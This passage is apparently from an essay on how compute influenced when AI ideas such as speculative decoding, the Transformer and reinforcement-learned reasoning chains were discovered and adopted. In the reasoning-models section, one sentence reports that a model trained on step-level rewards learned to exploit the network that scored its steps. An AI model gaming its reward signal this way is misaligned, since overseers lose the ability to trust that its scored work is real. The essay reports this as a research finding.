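For a = 0.8 and k = 4, this is 3.4. The real speed-up is smaller because drafting takes time too. If the small model takes a fraction c of the large model's time per token, we divide by 1 + kc. With c = 0.02 the speed-up is 3.1, and with c = 0.13 it is 2.2.

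Speculative decoding requires more arithmetic than ordinary decoding. In this example the large model processes five positions to produce 3.4 tokens, so it uses about 50% more FLOP per token than before. The method is useful only because arithmetic has become fast relative to reading memory, and it stops being useful when a chip has no idle arithmetic units, for instance because it is already serving many users at once.

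### Measured speed-ups

Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, tested the idea on Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. Leviathan and colleagues had used T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model. Both teams processed one request at a time, the setting most favourable to the method. The table separates random sampling, the usual way to generate varied text, from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

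| Large model | Draft model | Task | Speed-up, sampling | Speed-up, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL | 77 million parameters | English to German | 2.6x | 3.4x |
| T5-XXL | 77 million parameters | Summarising news | 2.3x | 3.1x |
| Chinchilla | 4 billion parameters | Summarising news | 1.9x | 2.0x |
| Chinchilla | 4 billion parameters | Writing code | 2.5x | not reported |

A more accurate draft model can give a smaller speed-up. When Leviathan and colleagues replaced the draft model for greedy translation with one ten times larger, the acceptance rate rose from 0.75 to 0.82 but the speed-up fell from 3.4x to 1.7x, because drafting took longer. Even a simple table of which word tends to follow another, with an acceptance rate of only 0.2, gave an estimated speed-up of 1.25x.

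Chinchilla's results also show how much memory speed limited generation. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 gigabytes. Chen and colleagues ran it on 16 of Google's TPU v4 chips, which can together read roughly 19 terabytes a second, so reading the weights once takes just over 7 milliseconds. Ordinary decoding reads all the weights for every token, so it can't be faster than that. Chinchilla took 14.1 milliseconds per token without drafting, and with drafting it took 5.7 when it wrote code.

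### The version from 2018

Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit had published most of the idea four years earlier, in *Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models* (2018). They added extra outputs to a Transformer so that it guessed several future tokens at once, then had the original model check the guesses in parallel and keep the longest run it would have produced itself. This roughly doubled translation speed with no loss of quality, and their fastest models were up to four times faster with a slight loss.

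Their method worked only for greedy decoding, and someone had to train the extra outputs. Speculative decoding removed both limits, since its acceptance rule preserves the large model's probabilities under random sampling and it can use existing models as they are. The date of first writing is 2018 or 2022, depending on how essential one considers the acceptance rule. The rule would have added little to a translation system in 2018, which normally looked for the most probable sentence anyway, but it is the main advance for a chatbot that samples its answers.

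### Compute as a means of discovery and as a source of new problems

Compute can help people discover an idea in two ways. They may need it to run the experiments that suggest or confirm the idea, or larger machines and models may create problems that make the idea worth having. To tell these apart, we can find the smallest equipment on which the idea works and ask whether anyone using that equipment would have wanted the idea.

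Speculative decoding works even with very small models. Leviathan and colleagues also tried a 97-million-parameter model with a 6-million-parameter draft model, and the acceptance rate was almost 0.9. In one example, the larger model needed only nine passes to write a sentence of 38 tokens. Researchers could have trained models of that size in 2018, and the proof that the acceptance rule is correct takes less than a page. But a chip can read 97 million weights in a fraction of a millisecond, so few people would have cared about the speedup.

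By 2022 Google had language models with 137 billion and 540 billion parameters and was trying to run them fast enough for people to use. Both speculative decoding papers begin with this problem. Training compute had made models larger and therefore slower, and two teams looked for a remedy at about the same time. The pressure came from inside the companies, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT only on 30 November 2022, too late to have prompted the work.

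This is the best support so far, though still partial, for the version of claim A in which machines determine the problems that researchers encounter. Stern and colleagues complained about slow generation in 2018 with models that were tiny by the standards of 2022, so the problem grew gradually. Growing compute explains why more people wanted a solution and why it was worth more, but not why nobody found the acceptance rule in 2019 or 2020.

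The distinction also changes which date we should compare with the supply of compute. If compute is a means, the discovery should follow the point when there is enough compute to run the experiment, but if compute is a source of problems, the discovery should follow the arrival of large models in daily use, however little compute the experiment needed. Estimating the minimum compute for a test works well for backpropagation and convolutional networks, but it would have dated speculative decoding several years too early.

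### Checking independence from the papers

Simultaneous discovery is evidence of a common cause only if neither group learned the idea from the other. Published papers contain several clues about whether one did.

| Clue | Variational autoencoders | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | University of Amsterdam; DeepMind | Google Research; DeepMind, both part of Alphabet |
| People thanked in both papers | None | Blake Hechtman |
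| Earlier work cited in both | Six references, mostly from 2012 or later | The 2018 blockwise paper and a 2019 paper on the memory limit, among others |
| What they say of each other | "Developed simultaneously"; "developed independently of ours" | "Concurrently and independently"; "an independent implementation" |

The statements are useful, but they come from people with an interest in the answer, and readers should check which version of a paper contains them. Kingma and Welling's first version appeared before the other paper, so they must have added their remark about its independence in a revision. They also cite an October 2013 paper co-written by Daan Wierstra, one of the DeepMind authors. That paper combined autoencoders with probabilistic models, but its codes were binary, so it could not have used the random step. Someone in Amsterdam could have learned from it that DeepMind was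 interested in the subject, but could not have learned the solution.

The links between the speculative decoding teams are closer. Both thank Hechtman for help with XLA, Google's software for running models on its chips. Leviathan and colleagues also thank Reiner Pope, whose paper on running large models efficiently is cited by Chen and colleagues. Someone who helps two teams could carry an idea between them, but that is not evidence that anyone did. The DeepMind paper credits John Jumper with the acceptance rule, and Jumper, Charlie Chen and Geoffrey Irving with the initial proposal. Google Research's 2024 retrospective thanks Chen, but contact after publication doesn't show how the work began.

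Both teams found the same acceptance rule, as two teams looking for the best one should, because no rule that preserves the large model's probabilities can accept more drafts. Matches in arbitrary details are better evidence that one team knew of the other's work. The notation differs, since one paper uses p for the large model and q for the small one and the other does the reverse, but both use the name "speculative sampling". The DeepMind team had two months to read the earlier paper and adopt its term, so the shared name suggests that they knew of the other work before they published, which they acknowledge.

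There is no sign of copying in either pair, but the autoencoder papers are better evidence that a whole field was ready for an idea. The speculative decoding teams used the same company's chips, drew on some of the same colleagues and faced the same pressure to make large models faster, so conditions within Google alone may explain why both arrived at the idea.

### How fast the two ideas spread

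Variational autoencoders became a common research tool within about three years. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) cites versions for converting one speaker's voice into another's, for graphs and for controlling generated text, all from 2016 or 2017. Kingma and Welling's paper had thousands of citations by 2020, according to *From the Expectation Maximisation Algorithm to Autoencoded Variational Bayes* (2020). The largest practical use of variational autoencoders came later, in image generators such as Stable Diffusion, where they compress pictures before another network works on them.

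Speculative decoding took about two years to go from a paper to a very widely used product. By December 2024, Google Search was using it in AI Overviews, and its inventors reported adoption throughout the industry. Claim C, that compute makes an idea worth adopting, explains this quite well. The models were large enough for the savings to matter, and switching was unusually easy because a company did not have to retrain its model or worry that the answers would get worse.

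Later methods improved the drafting. *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) compared several on Vicuna-33B, an open model. In one test, the original method made the model 1.8 times faster, Medusa made it 2.2 times faster, and EAGLE made it 2.8 times faster. Medusa adds extra outputs to the large model, much as Stern and colleagues had done. *Exploring and Improving Drafts in Blockwise Parallel Decoding* (2024) returned to the 2018 design directly, so the older idea spread partly because the newer one had made the problem popular.

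*Speculative cascades* (Narasimhan and Menon, September 2025) combined speculative decoding with cascades, which use a small model where it is good enough and a large one otherwise. *Supercharging LLM inference on Google TPUs* (Yu, Mu and colleagues, May 2026) reported threefold speed-ups from a different way of drafting. Google has also extended speculative decoding to explore several possible continuations at once, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Google Research — A New Era of Innovation* (2026). By October 2026 both Nvidia and vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, had user documentation for speculative decoding, which *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) cites. This documentation is better evidence of spread than citations are, because it means that people can switch the method on.

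In practice, the guarantee of unchanged output depends on the software. *Speculative Decoding in Practice* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes three bugs in official releases of EAGLE-3, a later version of EAGLE. One of them cut answers short without warning. Another bug, in the serving program SGLang, miscounted tokens and made the method look about 35% slower than it was. Some researchers now give up the guarantee on purpose. *Margins, Not Windows* (2026) proposes a faster, "lossy" form that accepts some drafted tokens the exact rule would reject.

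## The Transformer and gains that grow with compute

Speculative decoding works because a large model can check several drafted tokens in a single pass. That ability comes from the Transformer, which can process all the tokens of an existing text at once, whereas the older LSTM has to process them one at a time.

Researchers have measured how an idea's gain changes with compute most carefully for the Transformer. In small training runs, it needs about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to do equally well, and its advantage appears to grow in larger runs. That growth fits claim C, that compute makes an idea worth adopting. The advantage in small runs fits less well with claim B, that researchers need compute to tell good ideas from bad, because they could have done a small run well before anyone built a Transformer.

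### Recurrence and self-attention

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, short for long short-term memory, in 1997. It is a recurrent network, which means that it reads a text from left to right and carries a memory along. In its usual form, it updates the memory c at each token t like this:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

Here g_t is new information from the current token. The gates f_t and i_t are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new information to add. If f_t is 0.9 at every step, only about half a percent of the original memory is left after 50 tokens, so the network has to learn to keep f_t close to 1 for anything it will use later.

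Step 500 needs the result of step 499, so a chip with thousands of arithmetic units cannot compute both steps at once. The backward pass has the same problem. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, however many units are available.

Self-attention connects every token directly to every other. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, known as a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for token i is a weighted average of the values:

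$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

The dot product of a query and a key is large when the two match, and d is the number of entries in each. The second formula, the softmax, turns the scaled dot products into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose a text has three tokens, d is 4, and the query of the third token has dot products of 0, 2 and 4 with the three keys. Dividing by 2, the square root of d, gives 0, 1 and 2, and the softmax gives weights of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If the values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, the output is about 2.58.

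Within a Transformer layer, the output for one token does not depend on the output for any other, so a chip can compute them all together. But the network compares every pair of tokens. For a text of n tokens with d numbers per token, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) gives the number of operations as proportional to n²d for a self-attention layer and nd² for a recurrent one. With d = 512, self-attention takes about a tenth as much arithmetic as a recurrent layer for a sentence of 50 tokens, but about ten times as much for a document of 5,000.

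A full Transformer runs several attention calculations side by side, then applies an ordinary layer that treats each token separately. It repeats these two steps several times, with shortcut connections around each step. It also adds a code for each token's position, because attention alone ignores word order. When the model writes new text, it still has to produce tokens one at a time, so most of the benefit of parallel processing comes in training.

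### Dating the design and its parts

Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention for translation in 2014, adding it to a recurrent network so that the network could use the relevant words of the source sentence instead of compressing the whole sentence into one vector. In 2016 and early 2017 several groups used self-attention, in which the words of a single text attend to each other, for reading comprehension, summarization and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of these groups also kept a recurrent network.

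Vaswani and colleagues removed recurrence altogether in a paper of 12 June 2017, which also showed that the design worked. On a standard test of English to German translation, the design scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier system, which combined several networks, scored 26.4. The first writing and the demonstration at scale have the same date if the idea is the full design, but are three years apart if the idea is attention. Recurrent systems that used attention had set records in the meantime.

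The design spread to language models in 2018, with OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT. By 2023 all the top models on GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, were Transformers, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). Transformers took longer to spread to vision. In 2020 a team at Google built one for images that did slightly worse than convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, but better when first trained on about 300 million. A vision laboratory that had only ImageNet to train on therefore had a good reason to keep using convolutional networks.

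### The fast-weight networks of 1991

Schmidhuber published a possible ancestor of the Transformer in 1991. It consisted of two networks. The slow one had ordinary weights, which stayed fixed after training, and it continually changed the weights of the fast one in response to the input. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed how closely this resembles attention. If we leave out the softmax and let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the attention formula becomes

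$$y_i = \sum_{j\le i} v_j\,(k_j\cdot q_i) = W_i\,q_i, \qquad W_i = W_{i-1} + v_i\,k_i^{\top}$$

The network keeps one table of numbers, W, so it no longer needs to store all the old keys and values. It adds to W at each token and multiplies W by the query to look something up. The slow network changed the fast one's weights by essentially the same rule.

Suppose the network stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 7 under the key (0, 1). The table is then (5, 7), and the query (0, 1) correctly returns 7. If the network also stores 9 under the key (0.6, 0.8), the table becomes (10.4, 14.2), and the same query returns 14.2. A table can hold only as many associations without interference as a key has entries, which is two in this example. A standard Transformer avoids this limit by storing every key and value separately, but its memory grows with the text.

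The 1991 version also differed in that it passed the table through an extra function and did not compute a separate query. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) point out in *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* that it was broader than its descendants in one respect, because the fast network could have any structure. Schmidhuber's goal was similar to that of the Transformer's designers. The title of the 1992 journal version, listed in the references of *Higher-order Linear Attention* (2025), calls the method "An alternative to dynamic recurrent networks".

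The 2021 paper is fairly modest about priority, because it credits self-attention itself to work from 2016 and 2017.

Someone who read the 1991 report could have built a layer that stores associations and looks them up, but not a Transformer, which also needs the softmax, the position codes and a way to train a deep stack of layers. I would therefore date the idea for the layer to 1991 and the Transformer to 2017. The Transformer worked as soon as it was published, and dating it to 1991 would wrongly imply a 26-year delay.

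Equivalences of this kind are also easier to find afterwards. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) notes that Ba and colleagues saw the link between fast weights and attention in 2016, when attention was already popular. Vaswani and colleagues do not cite the fast-weight papers. A historian who searches thirty years of literature for formulas that reduce to a famous one will often find some, but they may be little evidence of what anybody could have recognized at the time.

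### Small changes, small gains

Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which algorithms were responsible. The figures here come from the latest version of their paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, except where an earlier version is mentioned.

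They ran ablations on a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, removing or replacing one component at a time, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

| Newer component | Older alternative | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer | Rescaling them after it | 1.87x |
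| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | Ordinary gradient descent with momentum | 1.67x |
| Rotary position codes | The wave-shaped codes of 2017 | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU, a more elaborate function inside each layer | GeLU, a simpler one | 1.17x |
| Common schedules for shrinking the step size | Each other | under 1.05x |

The gains do not simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" Transformer, undoing four of the later changes at once to approximate the 2017 design. Based on the separate results, the modern version should have been 3.55 times more efficient, but it was only 1.33 times more efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T because the other parts do not suit it. Studies that replace one part at a time can therefore exaggerate each part's contribution to progress.

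Six years of refinements to these components saved only about a quarter of the compute at this size, so someone who had built the 2017 design a few years earlier would have had most of the benefit without the refinements.

### How the gain grows

Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and tuned the step size for each design. Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss cannot fall below a certain level, which they set at 1.9. They fitted the rest with a power law:

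$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a larger exponent α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extending the lines to the compute used for large models in 2017 widens the gap to about 77 times.

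We can derive the growth of the gain from the two exponents. If both designs reach the same loss, then

$$G(C) \propto C^{\,1-0.067/0.093} \approx C^{\,0.28}$$

where C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the gain by about 1.9. The exponent is almost twice the one in the toy model of noticing and switching, and would roughly halve the wait between the two.

The retro Transformer's exponent is close to the modern one's, so most of the steeper slope was already there in 2017. Later changes shifted the scaling line without changing its slope much, and switching from AdamW to ordinary gradient descent did not change the slope either.

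Other estimates of the Transformer's gain vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues cite one of 20x to 50x at around 10^19 FLOP, which is reasonably close to their own. They also attribute a figure of 60x to Ho and colleagues, but a version of Ho and colleagues' study gives about 7x, or nearly two years of progress. Ho and colleagues compared published models rather than running experiments, and they warn that this figure may be too low if the Transformer also made it easier to use more compute.

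### Where a gain of 3,360x comes from

Gundlach and colleagues found one other gain that changes with compute: the 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its training text. Under the original 2020 rule, a team with ten times the compute would have made its model about 5.4 times as large but used only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla work found that the two should grow at about the same rate, or roughly threefold each. Gundlach and colleagues used published formulas to calculate how much compute the original rule wastes. The two rules almost agree at around 10^20 FLOP, and the waste increases as runs grow beyond that.

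They combined everything and estimated that a 2023 model was 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM would have been at 2023's level of compute.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, under the 2020 rule | 352x | 72% |
| Correction of the rule in 2022 | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | about 2.6x | 12% |

Logarithms make sense here because the gains multiply. A change worth 100x contributes as much as two changes worth 10x each, so it should count twice as much as either. The two changes whose gains grow with compute account for

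$$\frac{\ln(352 \times 3.7)}{\ln 3{,}360} \approx \frac{7.17}{8.12} \approx 88\%$$

of the total. On this account, much of what looked like a steady stream of new algorithms was one design from 2017 becoming more valuable as people used it in larger runs. The apparent speed of progress then depends on what we compare with. Measured against an LSTM, Transformers with experts improve every year that compute grows. Measured against a modern Transformer without experts, the very same models stay at a constant 2x, because the study assumes that experts double efficiency at every scale.

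Forethought used the first version of the paper to estimate that if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain between 2017 and 2025 would have been 155x instead of 21,400x. Nearly all of the 155x would still have come from the switch to the Transformer. So a field with no growth in compute would still have had good reason to adopt the Transformer, though a much weaker one.

### How reliable the figures are

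The 3,360x figure depends on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI objected that the first version used LSTM runs of under 10^17 FLOP to draw conclusions about 10^23 FLOP. The latest version includes slightly larger LSTMs, but the extrapolation is still almost as long. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, while holding the losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x.

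Even the 29x figure may rest partly on extrapolation. According to the fitted line, the LSTM needs roughly 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach the lower loss. But the team's largest LSTM run used only about 10^17 FLOP, estimated from the rule of thumb for training compute and the team's 40 tokens per parameter. The 7.9x figure is safer because both designs reached the higher loss within the range of the experiments.

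The LSTM in the comparison had a single layer. Gundlach and colleagues also tried two layers, which did worse at every size they tested. That supports using one layer in small models, but Google's 2016 translation system stacked eight LSTM layers in each half, so engineers at the time evidently thought that large networks needed depth. If a deeper LSTM does better in large runs, the true gap is smaller than 77x. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs.

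Two other choices affect the comparison in different directions. The texts were only 128 tokens long, too short to show the LSTM's trouble with distant words or the growing amount of compute that attention needs on long documents. Training also carried the LSTM's error signals back no more than 32 tokens, which may have hurt its performance.

The first version of the paper, from 2025, had gaps of 6.28x and 26x where the latest has 7.9x and 29x. It put the gap at 2017 compute at 91x and the total gain by 2023 at 6,930x, about twice the current figure. The two changes whose gains grow with compute had almost the same share of the total in both versions, 89% in the first and 88% in the latest. This is somewhat reassuring, but the share is measured in logarithms, so it was bound to be stable. Halving a total of several thousand changes its logarithm by less than a tenth.

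Better data is a rival explanation for the rest. Epoch AI thinks much of the measured progress may come from carefully selected training text and from text written by other models. Its example is DistilBERT, a small model that learned from BERT's outputs and kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of data, and they left it out of their total because they considered the published estimates too uncertain. Their total of 3,360x is less than a sixth of the 22,000x they set out to explain, so data could have contributed a lot without contradicting their experiments.

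### Mixture of experts

The assumption that mixture of experts always gives a 2x gain is probably wrong. Gundlach and colleagues took the 2x figure from earlier publications because the method is difficult to get working in very small models. Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute. One estimates 7x at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20x at 10^20 FLOP. These estimates can hardly both be right, since the larger gain comes at a hundredth of the compute.

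A comment under *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a forum post that announced the MIT study, suggests why some estimates are so low. It cites experiments from January 2025 in which a model that used an eighth of its parameters for each token had a gain of 3x, and one that used a thirty-second had a gain of 6x. But to get these gains, the models needed three and six times as much text per active parameter as an ordinary model. A study that gives both kinds of model the same text will miss much of the difference.

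Mixture of experts took far longer to be adopted than the Transformer, from 1991 to about 2024. The 2017 version for language models, which put experts between LSTM layers, counts as a demonstration at scale. In Vaswani and colleagues' comparison, it scored 26.0 on English-to-German translation, the best result for any single network before the Transformer. Noam Shazeer co-wrote both papers, and the Transformer beat the earlier model within months.

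A gain that grows with compute helps to explain why experts became common only when training runs were very large, but not why they took as long as they did. OpenAI trained GPT-3 without experts in 2020, using about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, well above the level at which the more cautious of Forethought's two studies finds a gain of 7x. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 with about a hundred times more compute and also did not use experts, because it wanted training to be as stable as possible. Experts also take up memory when they are idle, which a FLOP count does not measure.

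The gain available in 2020 may also have been much smaller than 7x. Gundlach and colleagues mention that researchers have only recently found good ways to increase the number of experts, and the higher estimates come from models that use these techniques. If so, the companies that ignored mixture of experts in 2020 were ignoring a weaker version than the one DeepSeek used in 2024, and the date of first writing again depends on how much of the method counts as the idea.

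### Why nobody built a Transformer earlier

According to the fitted lines, a Transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 with a little over 10^15 FLOP, and the LSTM needs about 10^16. Together, the two runs would have used about a fortieth of the compute that AlexNet used in 2012. At the speed AlexNet's team got from its two gaming cards, they would have taken between three and four hours, or perhaps a day or two if the LSTM used the cards less efficiently. Judging by compute alone, a student could have discovered that the Transformer was better about five years before anyone did.

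Claim B holds up well for the narrower idea behind Schmidhuber's 1991 networks. He could test it on toy problems, but no one could have shown in 1991 that it was a good way to model language. The workstation that trained the first digit reader would have needed about 160 years for the Transformer's training run alone.

Part of the answer for the later period is that FLOP is the wrong thing to count. It treats an operation in an LSTM and one in a Transformer as equal, although a chip can do many more of the Transformer's operations at once. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) and *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) both describe parallel training as a central advantage of the design, and the second adds that it lets language models learn efficiently from huge amounts of text. The advantage depends on the chip. An LSTM can make full use of a small graphics card by processing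 many sentences at once. As chips added arithmetic units, recurrent models left more of them idle, because a larger card needs more sentences at a time and, as Vaswani and colleagues note, memory limits how many fit, especially when they are long.

If this is right, hardware made people look for an alternative to recurrence, and several groups should have started looking at about the same time, which they did. Vaswani and colleagues name three other designs meant to reduce sequential computation, the Extended Neural GPU, ByteNet and ConvS2S, which came from Google, DeepMind and Facebook in 2016 and the first half of 2017. All three were built on convolution rather than attention. The number of steps needed to connect two words grows in proportion to the distance between them in ConvS2S and with the logarithm of the distance in ByteNet, but is constant in a Transformer. The groups were not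 entirely separate, since Łukasz Kaiser worked on both the Extended Neural GPU and the Transformer.

This case looks more like speculative decoding than backpropagation. The problem was a multiple, and compute seems to have caused it, which supports the version of claim A in which machines determine the problems that researchers encounter. As far as the published record shows, the solution was not a multiple. It is quite possible that another group would have dropped recurrence and convolution within a year or two if Google's had not, but we can't check because news of the Transformer would have stopped any such attempt.

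The case for large datasets is a little weaker. The smallest models in the MIT experiments trained on about 64 million tokens of web text. Many language researchers before 2013 used the Penn Treebank, which has roughly a million words for training, few enough that even a small network can start to memorise them. There, an LSTM with careful safeguards against memorising was a sensible choice, and a Transformer might have looked no better. But a benchmark with nearly a billion words appeared in 2013, and the 36 million pairs of English and French sentences that Vaswani and colleagues used were a standard set from 2014. A shortage of data can therefore explain why nobody noticed the Transformer's advantage in 2012 much better than it can explain why nobody had noticed it by 2015.

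Some of the other ingredients were also missing in 2012. The Transformer of 2017 used Adam, the forerunner of AdamW, from 2014, residual connections from 2015 and a method of rescaling each layer's numbers from 2016. The ablations suggest that a worse choice of training method or rescaling loses less than a factor of two, but they do not include a deep Transformer with no residual connections and no rescaling, which might have failed to train. The student with two gaming cards would have had to invent several of these as well as the Transformer. All of them, along with self-attention, were in print by the middle of 2016, and the full design followed within about a year.

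A loss of 5.3 would not have impressed many people either, because it means the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely ones. An eightfold saving at that level is striking if you already suspect that the saving will grow, but a researcher in 2014 had no particular reason to suspect that and could easily have blamed the difference on a badly tuned LSTM. Vaswani and colleagues persuaded the field with record translation scores from a model trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips.

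## Reasoning models and replication after an announcement

The paper that introduced the Transformer described the whole design, so other groups could build it themselves. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced that its language model o1 had become much better at hard problems by writing long chains of reasoning before it answered, and that reinforcement learning had taught it to do this. OpenAI did not publish the method. In January 2025 two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, published methods of this kind within days of each other, for their models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5.

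The January papers appeared at nearly the same time. Both groups could have read OpenAI's announcement, which would explain the timing at least as well as a new supply of compute would.

### Rewarding chains that end in the right answer

A chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics the program only has to compare the final answer with the known one, and in programming it can run the model's code on test cases, so nobody has to write or grade the steps.

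Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe DeepSeek's version, called GRPO. For each question q the model writes a group of answers, each with its own chain, and answer i receives a reward r_i of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The procedure compares each answer with its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

It then changes the model's weights θ in roughly this direction:

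$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_i A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$$

Here π is the probability that the model writes answer o_i. An answer with a positive A becomes more likely and one with a negative A less likely. The full method also limits the size of each change and keeps the model close to a recent copy of itself.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers and four are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage A of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is right, it gets 3.87. If all 16 are wrong, no answer is better than the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

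DeepSeek applied this directly to the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which had learned only to predict text. The team rewarded only correct answers and the use of a fixed format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, a total of 5.3 million answers. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Its chains of thought became much longer, although the team didn't reward length, and it checked its own work more often. Late in the run, the team doubled the maximum length to about 65,000 tokens, and accuracy jumped.

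### Two dates for the first writing

Most of the ingredients were already in print. In 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained language models to write intermediate steps on a "scratchpad" when they added numbers or traced programs. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which a few worked examples get a large model to write out its steps. The same year Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, a self-training method in which a model repeatedly generates chains of reasoning and trains on those that end in the right answer.

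STaR is closer to the later method than its name suggests. If we use the rewards themselves in place of A, every wrong answer counts for zero and the sum above becomes

$$\sum_{i\ \text{correct}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$$

This is ordinary training on the correct chains, which is the core of STaR. GRPO also makes wrong chains less likely, and it updates the model after every batch instead of in long rounds. Guo and colleagues cite STaR and say their work differs in rewarding only final answers and in starting from a base model that has not first learned from human demonstrations.

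The idea was therefore first written down in 2022 if it is to reinforce chains of reasoning that reach the right answer, and in January 2025 if it is the full method that produces long, self-correcting chains. If we use the later date, the public demonstration came four months before the first usable description, which reverses the usual order. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the AIME problems with one attempt each, against 12% for GPT-4o, its earlier model, but nobody could have built o1 from that announcement.

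### What the announcement gave away

In the announcement, OpenAI said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, that the process needed little data, and that accuracy rose steadily with more training and more time to think. It did not say how it scored the chains or where the training problems came from. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, still had to ask how OpenAI selected among the chains that its model generated. OpenAI also did not show users the raw chains, and gave "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons. This made it harder for competitors to train a model on o1's reasoning.

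Experts could still guess the general approach. In a discussion among users of the proof-checking language Lean (Zulip Chat Archive, *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*, 2024), Jason Rute wrote within minutes that o1 resembled successful theorem-proving systems, which combine search, or extra computation at the time of use, with reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek tried search and gave it up. The team had its model split answers into parts and explored different continuations with Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. But text branches far more than a board game does, and the team could not train a good enough network to judge unfinished answers. It also tried rewarding individual steps, but steps were hard to define and check, and the model learned to exploit the network that scored them. Guo and colleagues found that a simple check of the final answer worked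 better in large-scale training, a result that was not in OpenAI's announcement.

### Whether the January papers are twins

R1 and Kimi k1.5 were probably developed independently. A few days would not have been enough to copy the work, since R1-Zero's final training run alone took 198 hours. The methods also differ in details that each team was free to choose. Moonshot's team penalised long answers (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*), while R1-Zero's reward ignored length.

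In relation to OpenAI's work, the January papers are best described as replications of a result whose method was secret. OpenAI had announced four months earlier that reinforcement learning on chains of thought works, and neither team is likely to have missed the news, so the papers are neither twin discoveries nor rediscoveries of that fact. They may still be twins as recipes, because each team had to find out for itself how to make the training work.

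DeepSeek may have started before the announcement. It had published GRPO earlier in 2024 and was already using it to improve mathematical reasoning. A revised version of the R1 paper also describes experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model released in August 2024, "prior to the launch" of o1. That phrase could refer to the experiments, which would make part of DeepSeek's discovery independent of o1, or only to the model's release.

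The second reading seems more likely. The stated purpose was to use a model that had never seen text from a reasoning model, which depends only on the model's age. The first reading would leave at most about six weeks for a run of about 10,000 steps. It is also hard to reconcile with the team's account of its early work, in which a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts repeatedly failed to improve on AIME.

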